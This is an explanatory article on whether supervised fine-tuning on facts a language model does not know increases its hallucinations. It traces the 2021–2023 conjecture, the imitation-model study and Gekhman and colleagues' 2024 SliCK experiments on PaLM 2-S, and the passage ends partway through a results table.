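# Does fine-tuning a language model on facts it does not know make it hallucinate more? The evidence from controlled experiments

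## What was suspected before anyone tested it, 2021 to 2023

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or a fragment of one) given the text so far, and it writes by picking one token after another. Such models often state falsehoods fluently and confidently, and researchers call these false statements hallucinations. Developers turn a raw model into an assistant by training it on example questions with good answers, and some of those answers contain facts the model has not already learned. From 2021 onwards, several researchers argued that this practice would teach a model to make things up. Controlled experiments on the claim began to appear in 2024.

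### Training and questioning a model

During pretraining, developers adjust the network's weights (the numbers that determine its predictions) until it predicts the next token well across an enormous collection of text. The result, called a base model, has a great many facts stored in its weights but is not good at conversation. Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, explains that this is because a question in ordinary text may precede an answer, more questions, or a remark that the question is important, and a base model can produce any of these continuations.

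Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual fix. Developers collect prompts paired with desired answers and continue training the base model to predict the next token on these pairs. People write the answers, or another, often stronger, model generates them. Many developers then add reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model writes its own answers, a person or an automatic judge scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

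The suspicion about new facts concerns only what Goldberg calls knowledge-seeking requests, which the model has to answer from its weights. It doesn't apply when a user pastes in an article and asks for a summary, because the facts are in the prompt. Researchers study knowledge-seeking requests through closed-book question answering, meaning factual questions with no document to consult.

Most of the experiments build their questions from fact triplets, which are facts written as subject, relation and answer. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024), an early controlled test of the suspicion, for example turns the triplet (Paris, located in, France) into the question "Where is Paris located?" with the reference answer "France". Triplets make it easy to check, one fact at a time, what a particular model knows. A fact counts as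 known if the base model can produce the right answer when a researcher asks repeatedly under several prompts, and as unknown if it never does. Since a base model may not answer a bare question, researchers usually place a few solved questions before the real one to show it the format.

The usual way to score the answers is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it agrees with the reference answer. This is easy to apply but somewhat harsh, since a correct answer in different words gets no credit. Gekhman and colleagues compared exact match with word-level F1, which gives credit for shared words, and found that the two correlated strongly in their setting.

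An epoch is one full pass over the fine-tuning set, and a model has fitted an example once it gives the desired answer to that training question. Researchers keep two other sets of questions out of training: a development set, which they check while training runs, and a test set, which they save for the final measurement. Accuracy on the training questions normally keeps rising from epoch to epoch. Accuracy on the development set often rises for a while and then falls because the model starts to overfit, memorizing its examples and getting worse on other questions. The standard precaution is early stopping, which means keeping the model from the epoch with the highest development accuracy. The alternative is training to convergence, which means continuing until the model has fitted the whole fine-tuning set.

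### Two sets of questions

Two collections of triplet questions recur in this literature. Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021) built one of them, EntityQuestions, in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* to expose weaknesses in programs that search Wikipedia for passages relevant to a question. They chose 24 relations from Wikidata, a free database of structured facts, and wrote a question template for each. One template produces "Where was Arve Furset born?" Furset, a composer and jazz musician, was born in Askvoll, in western Norway, and a model that answered "Norway" would score nothing under exact match. They drew up to 1,000 facts per relation for evaluation and left out relations with only a handful of possible answers, such as gender. Leaving these out also suits closed-book tests, because a model could often guess the answers.

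Each fact in EntityQuestions has a supporting sentence in Wikipedia, so a model pretrained on Wikipedia has probably seen most of these facts. "Unknown" will therefore often mean that the model saw a fact but did not learn it. Many of the subjects are obscure. Sciavolino and colleagues estimated how common a subject is by counting the Wikipedia hyperlinks to it, and found that the neural search programs did well on the most common subjects and much worse on rare ones.

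PopQA comes from *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022), which examines when a model can rely on its own weights and when it should look something up. Its questions also begin as Wikidata triplets, but each has a popularity score that approximates how often people discuss the subject on the web. "Where is Paris located?" would have a high score, and the same question about a hamlet would have a low one. A low score makes it more likely that a given model lacks the fact, but the score is the same for every model, so what each model knows still has to be checked separately.

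### The conjecture

Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the desired answer even when that answer states a fact the model doesn't know, so it can push the model to assert things its weights don't support. If that habit carries over to other questions, the model will invent answers there too. Gekhman and colleagues call this a common conjecture and credit it to Leo Gao, John Schulman and Yoav Goldberg, among others, who reached it in different ways.

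The earliest version is a post on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety research, by Gao (2021), *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*. Behavior cloning means training a system to reproduce what human experts did in a set of demonstrations, and SFT is a case of it. A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Gao's point is that a demonstrator who knows more than the model acts with a confidence that the model has no right to. The argument rests on one line of probability. Let x be what the demonstrator writes and h the information that the demonstrator has and the model lacks. A model that imitates well has to produce x with probability

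P(x) = Σₕ P(x | h) P(h).

Sampling from this sum is the same as drawing a value of h from the model's prior and then generating text as if the model had observed that value.

For example, suppose the demonstrators always state people's birthplaces correctly and without hedging, and for one person the model's prior gives 50% to one town, 30% to a second and 20% to a third. A model that imitates the demonstrators perfectly will name the first town 50% of the time, the second 30% and the third 20%. If its prior is accurate, it will be right in 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 38% of such cases. It words these guesses exactly like answers it has good grounds for, which Gao stresses as the worst feature of the problem. The mismatch does less harm when the model imitates someone who knows less than it does. It then gathers information it does not need and performs down to that person's level.

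Gao offered no experiment and pointed instead to the well-documented hallucinations of GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI models. These show that the phenomenon exists, but they are weak evidence about new facts in fine-tuning, because Gao's argument covers all imitation, including pretraining. On its own, the argument gives no reason to expect that fine-tuning on a few thousand unfamiliar facts would make a model noticeably worse than it already was after pretraining.

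John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, tied the argument to fine-tuning in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk that appeared online in April 2023. According to The Decoder, an AI news site, he pictured a pretrained model as containing a kind of knowledge graph, a web of linked facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that reads answers off the graph. If the graph already holds the genre of Star Wars, training the model to answer "Sci-Fi" when asked for it teaches the model to give correct answers but no new information. If the graph lacks the title of the spin-off film about Han Solo, training the model to answer "Solo" teaches it to answer without knowing, even though the training answer is correct. Schulman also said that wrong training answers can teach a model to withhold facts it has.

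The people who write training answers cannot see the graph, so they cannot avoid either mistake. Schulman expected the problem to be worse when developers train a small model on a large model's output, as Alpaca's developers had done with an OpenAI model. He thought the small model would learn to follow instructions and also to hallucinate more often. His remedy combined SFT examples that express uncertainty with RL to teach the model when to express it.

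Goldberg wrote his note the same month, mainly to spell out Schulman's reasoning. If the model knows the answer to a training question, SFT strengthens the right connection. If it does not, Goldberg argued, the model may memorize that one pair, which is harmless but not very useful, or it may generalize from the pair and learn to make things up. Developers want their models to generalize, so he concluded that supervised training "teaches the model to lie" on knowledge-seeking questions and that RL is necessary. He wrote that the argument "provably holds". But experiments are needed to find out which outcome dominates in a real network and how many epochs it takes, because neither can be worked out from the training objective alone.

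Readers raised this sort of doubt in the comments under Goldberg's note. One argued that Schulman's picture holds only if fine-tuning leaves the stored facts alone. If training updates all the weights, this reader said, the model stores the new fact as it learns to state it, much as in pretraining, and need not learn to answer without grounds. Another cited the paper on InstructGPT, OpenAI's earlier instruction-following model, which Schulman co-wrote. By this reader's account, the paper shows that models hallucinate less after SFT than before it or after RL. This is a fair challenge to the broad claim that SFT causes hallucination, but the narrower claim about unfamiliar facts could still be true. SFT could reduce hallucination overall by teaching a model to stay on task, even if the unfamiliar facts in the training set increased it.

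### The evidence in 2023

The closest thing to data came from a study of imitation models. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) tested the popular idea that developers could cheaply catch up with ChatGPT by fine-tuning open models on its output. The researchers trained GPT-2 and the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of LLaMA, Meta's open model, for one epoch on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations from public sources. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the outputs as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

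Much of that success was a matter of style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, base LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained imitator did so 81% of the time. The share of answers that GPT-4 judged authoritative in tone rose from 57% to 98%. But accuracy on Natural Questions, a standard set of factual questions, fell after training on the broad mix of conversations. It rose only when Gudibande and colleagues trained the same base models on 6,000 short factual questions that ChatGPT had written and answered in the style of Natural Questions.

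| Natural Questions score | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17 | 20 |
| After broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| After 6,000 targeted questions | 22 | 27 |

ChatGPT itself scored 31. Gudibande and colleagues endorsed the conjecture and suggested that developers may want to avoid fine-tuning on new knowledge altogether, citing Schulman, Gao and Goldberg.

Their numbers do not establish the conjecture. The drop of seven points for the smaller model and five for the larger fits it, but the training answers differed from the benchmark in length and style as well as factual content, and Gudibande and colleagues attributed such losses to a mismatch between conversational training data and the benchmarks. The gains in the last row count against a simple version of the conjecture. ChatGPT knew considerably more than either LLaMA model, so its 6,000 answers very likely included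 facts that LLaMA lacked, yet accuracy rose. Perhaps practice in the format outweighed the harm, or perhaps one epoch was too short for the unfamiliar facts to have much effect. The study cannot settle this because it did not sort its training examples by whether the base model already knew the facts.

### What a real test needs

An experimenter first has to sort facts into those the base model knows and those it doesn't. The experimenter has to do this separately for each base model, since one may know a triplet that another doesn't. The sorting also has to account for a model that answers correctly under one prompt and wrongly under another. Gekhman and colleagues devised a method for this, SliCK, which has four grades. The experimenter then has to control the proportion of unknown facts while keeping the size and subject matter of the fine-tuning set the same. Otherwise a change in accuracy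 could come from the amount of data or its style, as it could in the imitation study.

The informative test questions are ones that the base model could answer before fine-tuning and that the experimenter kept out of the fine-tuning set. Wrong answers to these questions can show whether learning to state unfamiliar facts also makes a model worse at using the facts it already has. If the base model never knew where Arve Furset was born, a wrong answer after fine-tuning reveals nothing about the effect of fine-tuning. Most of the later experiments count a wrong answer to a held-out known question as a hallucination. This definition is narrower than what Gao or Schulman had in mind, since they worried chiefly about a model that guesses when it should admit ignorance.

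## The first controlled test, May 2024: how it was built

Gekhman and colleagues, from Google Research and the Technion in Israel, posted their experiment in May 2024 and presented it that November at EMNLP, a leading conference on language processing. They fine-tuned one base model, PaLM 2-S, the middle of Google's five PaLM 2 sizes, on many versions of a small set of questions. The versions differed in how many of their facts the model already knew, and the team tried to hold everything else constant.

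All the questions came from EntityQuestions. The team trained on 12 of its 24 relations, including birthplaces, spouses, capitals and record labels, and chose the 12 at random to avoid any suspicion of cherry-picking. They dropped questions with more than one correct answer, about 4% of the total, which left 81,700 training questions and 10,481 test questions.

### Sorting the facts

To find out which of these facts PaLM 2-S knew, the team put four solved questions about the same relation before each question it asked. For example, before "What kind of work does Ron Konopka do?" (reference answer "geneticist"), the prompt listed the occupations of four other people: a film director, an actor, a philosopher and a politician. The choice of solved questions affected the model's answer, so the team drew ten random sets of four for each relation and asked every question with each set.

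For each prompt, the team collected one answer by greedy decoding and 16 by sampling. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable next token, so it gives the same answer every time. Sampling draws each token at random according to its probability, and the temperature setting controls how often it picks a less probable token. The team sampled at a temperature of 0.5 and limited each draw to the 40 most probable tokens. With ten prompts per question, this made 170 answers per question and more than 15 million for the whole dataset.

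The team scored every answer by exact match. They then computed the fraction of correct answers, which they call P_Correct, separately for the ten greedy answers and the 160 sampled ones. These two fractions determine the grade. The method is called SliCK, short for Sampling-based Categorization of Knowledge.

| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Sample question | Reference answer | Some of the model's answers |
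|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | All right | Any | Who founded Science of Mind? | Ernest Holmes | Ernest Holmes |
| MaybeKnown | Some right | Any | What is the capital of Toledo District? | Punta Gorda | Belmopan, Punta Gorda |
| WeaklyKnown | None right | At least one right | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? | Journalist | Film director, actor, musician, journalist |
| Unknown | None right | None right | Where is Benedict located? | Hubbard County | Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington, Texas |

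The wrong answers are often of the right type. Belmopan, for example, is the capital of Belize, the country that contains Toledo District. The Benedict result is partly due to an ambiguous question, because several American towns have that name and the question does not specify which one. Exact match would also have marked "Minnesota" wrong, although the Benedict in Hubbard County is in that state.

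The rule for calling a fact known is generous, since one correct answer in 170 is enough. Gekhman and colleagues reason that a model that sometimes answers correctly must have some association with the fact. This is convincing for questions about an obscure person's spouse, but less so for questions whose answer is a country, because the model is more likely to guess correctly by luck at least once in 160 draws. Only 364 of the 7,890 questions asking which country a place is in were classified as Unknown, compared with 4,170 of the 7,921 birthplace questions. Guessing probably explains only a little of this gap, because the model gave the right country under all ten prompts for more than half of the country questions.

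The team report that EntityQuestions as a whole is 24% HighlyKnown, 23% MaybeKnown, 17% WeaklyKnown and 36% Unknown. Their counts for the 12 training relations give a slightly different split of about 24, 25, 17 and 34%.

### Mixing the fine-tuning sets

Because the grades were spread unevenly across relations, the team varied the unknown share within each relation. In a set that is half unknown, half of the birthplace questions and half of the country questions are unknown. If the team had drawn unknown questions at random, the sets with more unknown facts would also have had more birthplace questions and fewer country questions, so they would have differed in subject matter too.

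Every set contains 6,142 questions because the team also wanted sets made up of a single grade, all with the same size and balance of relations. The scarcest grade in each relation therefore limited how many questions each set could include from that relation. For example, there were only 369 HighlyKnown birthplace questions and only 364 Unknown country questions. Adding up the smallest count in each of the 12 relations gives 6,142. The team built one further set that kept the natural proportions of the four grades.

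Because the training sets were all the same size, each unknown question took the place of a known one. A model trained on many unknown facts might therefore do badly only because it had fewer useful examples, even if the unknown ones did no harm. To separate these explanations, the team made a copy of each mixed set with the unknown questions removed. For a set with 25% unknown facts, the copy has about 4,600 questions, all known. If unknown facts simply don't help, a model trained on the mixed set should do as well as one trained on the copy, and if they are harmful it should do worse.

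All the facts were real. The team considered inventing some to guarantee that the model did not know them, but worried that results with invented facts might differ from results with real ones.

They also tested whether any damage would spread to kinds of question the model had not been fine-tuned on. Of the 12 relations held out of training, they discarded five as too similar to the training relations. One used the same wording as a training question, "Where is X located?", and another asked where people died, which might draw on the same knowledge as the training question about where they were born. The remaining seven, which cover owners, authors, languages, manufacturers, creators, performers and founders, made up a separate test of 5,848 questions.

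### Training

Each fine-tuning example consisted of the instruction "Answer the following question", a question, and the reference answer as the target. The prompt included no solved examples. The team updated all of the model's weights. Methods that train only a small number of added weights may behave differently, and the team left them for later work.

Training ran for 50 epochs at a learning rate (the setting that controls how far each update moves the weights) of 1e-5. The model saw 128 examples per update, for 48 updates per epoch and 2,400 in total. By the last epoch it had fitted every question in every set, so the team could compare early stopping with convergence on the same runs. After each epoch, they measured accuracy on the development set and recorded how many of the known and unknown training questions the model had fitted. Accuracy usually peaked between the fifth and tenth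 epochs. Because a model can train on an unknown fact for many epochs before it learns to give the desired answer, the record of fitted questions let the team tie a fall in accuracy specifically to learning unknown facts.

The learning rate was the most obvious arbitrary choice, and the team repeated the experiment at 1e-4 and 1e-6. They report that the conclusions held at both. (They call 1e-4 the slower rate, apparently by mistake, as it is ten times the original.)

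### Reading accuracy as hallucination

A wrong answer counts as a hallucination only if the base model knew the correct one. The team's main figure is accuracy on the whole test set, which includes questions the base model did not know, so they need an argument linking that accuracy to hallucination.

Suppose two models start from the same base model and train on different mixes. Neither training set contains any test fact, so both models should fail on the unknown test questions. Any difference in accuracy must then come from the known questions, where the less accurate model is failing to give answers that the base model could produce, which is the definition of a hallucination.

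The argument depends on keeping the training and test facts apart. The team removed training questions that overlapped with the test set, because even a different fact about the same person might help. EntityQuestions has questions about both Bruce Smith's occupation and his birthplace, for example. The filter removed only 2.1% of the training questions, far too few to stop common answers, such as country names, from appearing in both sets. The team's statement that no subjects or answers overlap therefore cannot be literally true of the answers. A fine-tuned model could get a few unknown questions right by learning which answers are common.

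The published numbers show how much this could matter. If u is the unknown share of the test set, then

overall accuracy = (1 − u) × accuracy on known questions + u × accuracy on unknown questions.

Here u, the share of test questions that are unknown, is 33%. The team reported accuracy by grade for five fine-tuning sets, at early stopping and at convergence, and accuracy on the unknown questions ranged from 0.4% to 3.2%. So the unknown questions can account for at most about 0.9 percentage points of the difference in overall accuracy between any two of these models. Any remaining difference comes from facts that the base model knew.

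The fine-tuned models do not decline to answer. The team checked this on a model trained on a set in which half the facts were unknown to it, and it answered every test question. A lower score therefore means more false statements, apart from a few correct answers that exact-match scoring marks as wrong.

The known questions include WeaklyKnown ones, which make up 18% of the test set. The base model's greedy answers to these were wrong under all ten prompts. When a fine-tuned model gets one wrong, the definition counts it as a hallucination, although the base model would usually have got it wrong too. The measure is therefore good for comparing fine-tuned models with one another, but it does not give the number of facts that a model got wrong because of fine-tuning. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) later used a more direct measure in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How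 to Fix It*, scoring only HighlyKnown facts that they had kept out of training.

Neither measure shows whether the model still has the fact, since a wrong answer looks the same either way. The model may have kept the fact but learned to answer without using it, which is roughly what Goldberg and Schulman feared. Or the updates that stored the new facts may have damaged the old one, in which case the model has forgotten it. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity, count both cases as hallucinations and leave the question open, whereas Kaplan and colleagues interpret the loss as forgetting. The distinction matters in practice because a better prompt might recover a fact that is still stored but could not recover one that is gone.

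### How good the sorting is

Nobody has an independent record of what a language model knows, so the team could only check SliCK indirectly. One check was whether the grades predict what a model can answer after fine-tuning. At early stopping, the models trained on the five sets mentioned above answered 95 to 99% of HighlyKnown test questions correctly, 53 to 70% of MaybeKnown, 7 to 14% of WeaklyKnown and less than 2% of Unknown. The grades are in the right order, and accuracy on Unknown questions peaked at only 3.2%, at convergence, which suggests that SliCK rarely labels a fact Unknown when the model can produce it. "Known" can mean little at the bottom of the scale, since even the best of these models missed six out of seven WeaklyKnown questions.

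Exact match could also make a known fact look unknown. The team read 100 of the base model's answers that exact match had rejected, half of them greedy and half sampled. Ninety were wrong, six were paraphrases of the right answer, and four were more or less specific than the reference answer. Wrong rejections are less likely to mislabel a question than this 10% rate suggests, because a question is graded Unknown only if all 170 answers are rejected. They would matter most for a fact that the model always words differently from the reference.

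Using ten prompts also made the grading more accurate. When the team graded the questions with fewer prompts, fine-tuned models answered more of the supposedly unknown ones correctly, which means the grading had missed facts the model knew.

Showing a model a question with a proposed answer and asking whether the answer is true or false takes much less computation than SliCK. Kadavath and colleagues had used the probability a model gives to "True" to have it judge its own answers. Gekhman and colleagues applied the same score to the reference answers and labeled a question unknown if the score fell below a threshold. They set the threshold so that both methods labeled about the same number of test questions unknown. Fine-tuned models correctly answered far more of the questions labeled unknown by the true-or-false score than of those labeled unknown by SliCK. SliCK therefore did better, though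 the team call the comparison preliminary. The comparison also somewhat favors SliCK, because it tests whether a model can produce an answer, which is also how SliCK grades questions.

A model may store a fact that it never produces. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such facts in three open, instruction-trained models with 7 to 9 billion weights. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 EntityQuestions questions and trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether an answer was correct. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates, and for 9% of all the questions the classifier ranked it above every wrong one, although the model had never generated it. Taken at face value, this means that the models stored some information about the answer to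 about one in six of the questions they never got right.

SliCK would grade such facts Unknown. PaLM 2-S is a base model that *Inside-Out* did not test, so its share of these facts may be different, but some of the 2024 experiment's "new" facts were probably already in its weights. If so, the sets with many unknown facts contained less new knowledge than their labels indicated, and the experiment would tend to understate the effect of facts that are completely new to the model.

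## What the 2024 test found: new facts are learned late, and accuracy falls as they are learned

PaLM 2-S learned to answer the questions it had some knowledge of long before it learned the others. When half of the fine-tuning set was known and half unknown, development accuracy peaked when the model gave the desired answer to most of the known training questions but only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Gekhman and colleagues found the same pattern in every mix they trained on. By the time accuracy peaked, usually after five to ten epochs, the model had trained on each unknown fact several times, in the same words, and still got most of them wrong.

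Fitting a known question takes only a small change to the weights, because the model already leans towards the right answer. Training mostly has to teach it to give that answer without the solved examples that came before each question during the sorting. To fit an unknown question, the model has to rank an answer that never came up in 170 attempts above all the ones that did. It has to do this for one particular subject, with little help from the other training questions.

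The team conclude that language models "struggle" to acquire new facts through fine-tuning and mostly learn to use what they already know. By "struggle" they mean only that the model takes many epochs. It eventually fit every unknown question, so it did learn the new facts, at least well enough to answer the exact training questions. The team did not test whether it could answer reworded versions.

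### More unknown facts, lower accuracy

PaLM 2-S did not know the answers to about a third of the test questions, so a model that answered all the others correctly, and only those, would score about 67%. The best score in the team's tables was 43.6%.

At any given number of epochs, sets with more unknown facts produced models with lower test accuracy. Within a single run, accuracy was usually highest at the best development epoch and lowest at the 50th, and the gap between the two widened as the unknown share rose. The largest drop the team report is 14 percentage points. They give exact scores for several of the sets:

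| Fine-tuning set | Unknown share | Accuracy at best development epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaybeKnown only | None | 43.6% | 43.2% | 0.4 |
| Natural proportions | About a third | 43.5% | 41.8% | 1.7 |
| Half known, half unknown | 50% | 43.0% | 38.8% | 4.2 |
| Unknown only | 100% | 37.5% | 25.8% | 11.7 |

The first row only approximates a mixed set with no unknown facts, because the known questions in the mixed sets come from all three known grades.

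At the best development epoch, the half-unknown set did nearly as well as the two sets above it, and accuracy fell clearly only for the set with no known questions. After 50 epochs, however, the half-unknown set had also lost accuracy, and the all-unknown set had lost almost three times as much, so the loss grew faster than the share of unknown questions.

### Taking the unknown questions out

The lower scores could still be due only to a shortage of known examples. The team had made the filtered copies of each mixed set to test this possibility.

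At the best development epoch, models trained on the mixed sets scored almost the same as models trained on the smaller copies, which contained only the known questions. The unknown questions had made little difference by then. After 50 epochs, the models trained on the mixed sets did much worse than those trained on the copies, and the gap was proportional to the share of unknown questions. The models trained on the copies lost very little accuracy between the best epoch and the last.

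The copies also got less training, but the extra updates on the full sets do not seem to explain the harm. The copy of the half-unknown set has 3,071 questions, which at 128 per update makes about 1,200 updates over 50 epochs, compared with 2,400 for the full set. Models trained on full-size sets made up only of HighlyKnown or only of MaybeKnown questions also took all 2,400 updates, and they lost just 0.5 and 0.4 points. Kaplan and colleagues later ran the same control on open models and treat it as the evidence that new facts cause the loss.

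The unknown questions therefore reduced accuracy on other questions only as the model learned their answers. This counts against Goldberg's view that merely memorizing an unfamiliar pair is harmless.

The result also supports one explanation for LLaMA's gains in the 2023 imitation study, which is that one epoch of training was too short for the model to learn many of the unfamiliar facts in ChatGPT's answers. The two experiments used different models and training settings, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

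### An estimate of the damage

After every epoch of every mixed run, the team recorded the test accuracy, the number of known training questions the model had fitted and the number of unknown ones it had fitted. They then used linear regression to find the formula that best matched all of these points:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × (known questions fitted ÷ all training questions) − 8.3 × (unknown questions fitted ÷ all training questions)

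The formula has an R² of 0.86, so it accounts for 86% of the variation in accuracy across the points. The constant is roughly the score of a model that has learned to answer in the right format but has fitted almost none of its training questions. The model trained only on unknown facts scored close to this, with 37.5% at the epoch where it did best on the development set. The two coefficients are nearly equal in size, so fitting an unknown question lowers accuracy about as much as fitting a known one raises it.

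In the formula, the second coefficient means that fitting 614 unknown facts, a tenth of the training set, lowers the model's accuracy by 0.83 points, or about 87 of the 10,481 test questions. That is about one more wrong answer for every seven new facts learned. The test questions are only a sample of what PaLM 2-S knew, so the total number of facts affected was presumably larger.

For the half-and-half set after the model has fitted all of it, each fraction is 0.5:

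36.9 + (7.3 × 0.5) − (8.3 × 0.5) = 36.9 + 3.65 − 4.15 = 36.4

The measured accuracy was 38.8%, so the formula's prediction is 2.4 points too low. For the all-unknown set, the formula gives 36.9 − 8.3 = 28.6%, which is 2.8 points above the measured 25.8%. For the set with natural proportions, which was not used to fit the formula, it gives about 39%, compared with a measured 41.8%. Errors of this size are unsurprising for a single line fitted to every epoch of every run, but they follow a pattern. The line overstates the damage when a third or half of the facts are new and understates it when all of them are. Gekhman and colleagues write that new facts "linearly increase" the tendency to hallucinate, which is fair as a rough summary, but the 8.3 coefficient is a poor guide to how much a small share of new facts would lower accuracy.

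The formula also cannot establish by itself that learning the new facts caused the loss of accuracy. As a run fits more unknown questions, the model takes more updates, its weights move further from their pretrained values, and it has longer to overfit the known questions. If any of these lowered accuracy, the regression would attribute the drop to the unknown facts, because it includes no other measure that keeps rising late in training. Neighboring epochs of the same run are also very similar, so the points provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests, which makes a high R² less impressive.

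The team chose how many unknown facts went into each training set, so some of the variation is experimental. The filtering test provides further evidence, because accuracy fell sharply only when the training set included unknown facts. Accuracy barely fell with the filtered copies, which went through the same 50 epochs with the same kinds of known questions, so neither training time nor overfitting on known facts can explain most of the loss.

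*Learning* the unknown facts is harder to separate from simply training on them for a long time, because the two go together in every run. The timing suggests that learning them, rather than exposure alone, lowers accuracy. A model's errors on training examples drive the updates to its weights, and confident errors produce large updates. In the early epochs the model got most of the unknown questions wrong, so they were causing large updates, yet removing them made no difference to test accuracy. If exposure alone lowered accuracy, some of the drop should have appeared then. The team concludes only that acquiring new knowledge "is correlated with" hallucination.

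### Which facts the model lost

In the all-unknown run, accuracy fell 11.7 points, from 37.5% to 25.8%. The team also scored this run separately on each grade of test question. Each grade's contribution to the overall loss is its change in accuracy multiplied by its share of the questions. HighlyKnown questions, for example, make up 2,464 of the 10,481, or 23.5%, and accuracy on them fell 39.8 points, so they account for 0.235 × 39.8 = 9.4 points of the loss.

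| Grade of test question | Number of questions | Accuracy at best development epoch | Accuracy after 50 epochs | Effect on overall accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 2,464 | 95.6% | 55.8% | −9.4 |
| MaybeKnown | 2,699 | 52.9% | 36.6% | −4.2 |
| WeaklyKnown | 1,856 | 6.5% | 12.2% | +1.0 |
| Unknown | 3,462 | 0.6% | 3.2% | +0.9 |

The model got about 110 of the HighlyKnown questions wrong at the best development epoch and about 1,090 wrong by the 50th epoch. The doubts about whether errors on WeaklyKnown questions count as hallucinations don't apply to these errors.

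The gains in the last two rows total only 1.9 points, but any gain there is odd. Learning which answers are common could explain some of it. Long training on unfamiliar facts may also have randomly reordered the model's ranking of candidate answers. Reordering can only hurt on HighlyKnown questions, where the right answer starts at the top, but it will sometimes help on WeaklyKnown questions, where a wrong answer starts at the top.

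The choice of training questions may also have contributed to the drop in HighlyKnown accuracy. Of the 2,464 HighlyKnown test questions, 1,727 ask for a country or a capital. The model can guess the answers to many country questions, for example from the sound of a name, and those it guesses correctly are not graded Unknown. The country questions in the all-unknown training set are therefore mostly ones where the obvious guess was wrong. Training on hundreds of them until the model had fitted every one might have weakened cues that normally lead it to the right country. Gekhman and colleagues reported accuracy by grade, not by relation, so we can't tell from their figures how much this mattered. It cannot be the whole explanation, because accuracy also fell on relations that the model never trained on.

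Training on some known facts also lowered accuracy. The model trained only on WeaklyKnown facts went from 39.2% to 35.4%, and its accuracy on HighlyKnown questions fell from 95.0% to 73.5%, about half as far as in the all-unknown run. SliCK counts WeaklyKnown facts as known, and so do the regression and the filtering test. The harm seems to depend on how far training has to push the model to make it give the desired answer, and unknown facts are the most extreme cases. The regression's positive coefficient for known facts is therefore an average over examples that helped and others that did harm when the model was trained on them alone for a long time.

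When the training set also contained plenty of known facts, accuracy instead fell more on MaybeKnown questions than on HighlyKnown ones. In the run with natural proportions, it fell by 5.9 points on MaybeKnown questions, from 67.6% to 61.7%, and by only 2.5 points on HighlyKnown questions, from 98.0% to 95.5%. Kaplan and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained on equal numbers of HighlyKnown and unknown facts. Regular training on known questions probably protects the facts the model knows best, so the losses are mainly in facts it already knew less reliably.

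### Why MaybeKnown examples did best

Training only on HighlyKnown facts gave lower accuracy than training only on MaybeKnown facts (40.5% versus 43.6% at the best development epoch), although HighlyKnown facts might seem the safest choice if unfamiliar facts are harmful.

| Accuracy at best development epoch | All test questions | HighlyKnown | MaybeKnown | WeaklyKnown | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
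| Trained on HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 98.7% | 60.1% | 9.0% | 0.6% |
| Trained on MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 98.4% | 69.9% | 12.1% | 1.0% |
| Trained on natural proportions | 43.5% | 98.0% | 67.6% | 14.1% | 1.8% |

Most of the advantage came from MaybeKnown test questions, on which the model trained on MaybeKnown facts scored 9.8 points higher. Weighted by the number of such questions, this accounts for 2.5 of the 3.1 points between the two training sets. On HighlyKnown questions the same model scored slightly lower (98.4% against 98.7%), but this difference was not statistically significant. The differences on MaybeKnown questions and on the whole test set were. To test significance, the team shuffled the test questions, split them into 100 subsets, scored each model on every subset and ran a paired t-test on the results.

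Gekhman and colleagues conclude that a model needs MaybeKnown examples in training to handle such facts well afterwards. This may be because HighlyKnown examples leave little to correct once the model has learned the format, since it already answers them correctly however the prompt looks. It answers MaybeKnown questions correctly only some of the time, so training on them pushes it towards the right answer it has stored. The benefit carried over to MaybeKnown facts that did not appear in training, so the model must have learned something general about getting answers out of its weights, in addition to strengthening its recall of the facts it trained on.

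At the best epoch, the model trained on the set with natural proportions was about as accurate as the one trained on the MaybeKnown set, although only around a quarter of its questions were MaybeKnown. A moderate number of MaybeKnown questions therefore seems to be enough. After 50 epochs its accuracy had dropped to 41.8%, compared with 43.2% for the MaybeKnown model. The team attribute the difference to the WeaklyKnown and unknown facts in the natural mix.

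Gekhman and colleagues use these results to qualify an influential 2023 proposal by Chunting Zhou and colleagues that a model gets nearly all of its knowledge and abilities from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it a style. Zhou's evidence was LIMA, a competitive assistant fine-tuned on only 1,000 carefully chosen examples. The slow learning of unknown facts fits the first half of this proposal. The second half fits less well, because the choice of known facts in the fine-tuning examples changed how much of its existing knowledge the model could use. If fine-tuning taught only style, that choice should not matter much, and 6,142 HighlyKnown questions in a very simple format should have been ample.

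This complicates filtering new facts out of the training data. Keeping only the facts that the model answers perfectly throws away the most useful examples. A looser filter that keeps every fact the model can occasionally answer lets in the WeaklyKnown facts, which hurt accuracy when the team trained on them alone for 50 epochs.

### Questions of a kind the model never trained on

The damage also reached the seven relations that the team had kept out of training. A higher unknown share again meant lower accuracy, and again most of the harm came once the model had fitted the unknown facts. The drops were smaller, at up to 6 points compared with up to 14 on the trained relations. The same kind of regression gives:

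| | Constant | Known facts fitted | Unknown facts fitted | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 12 trained relations | 36.9 | +7.3 | −8.3 | 0.86 |
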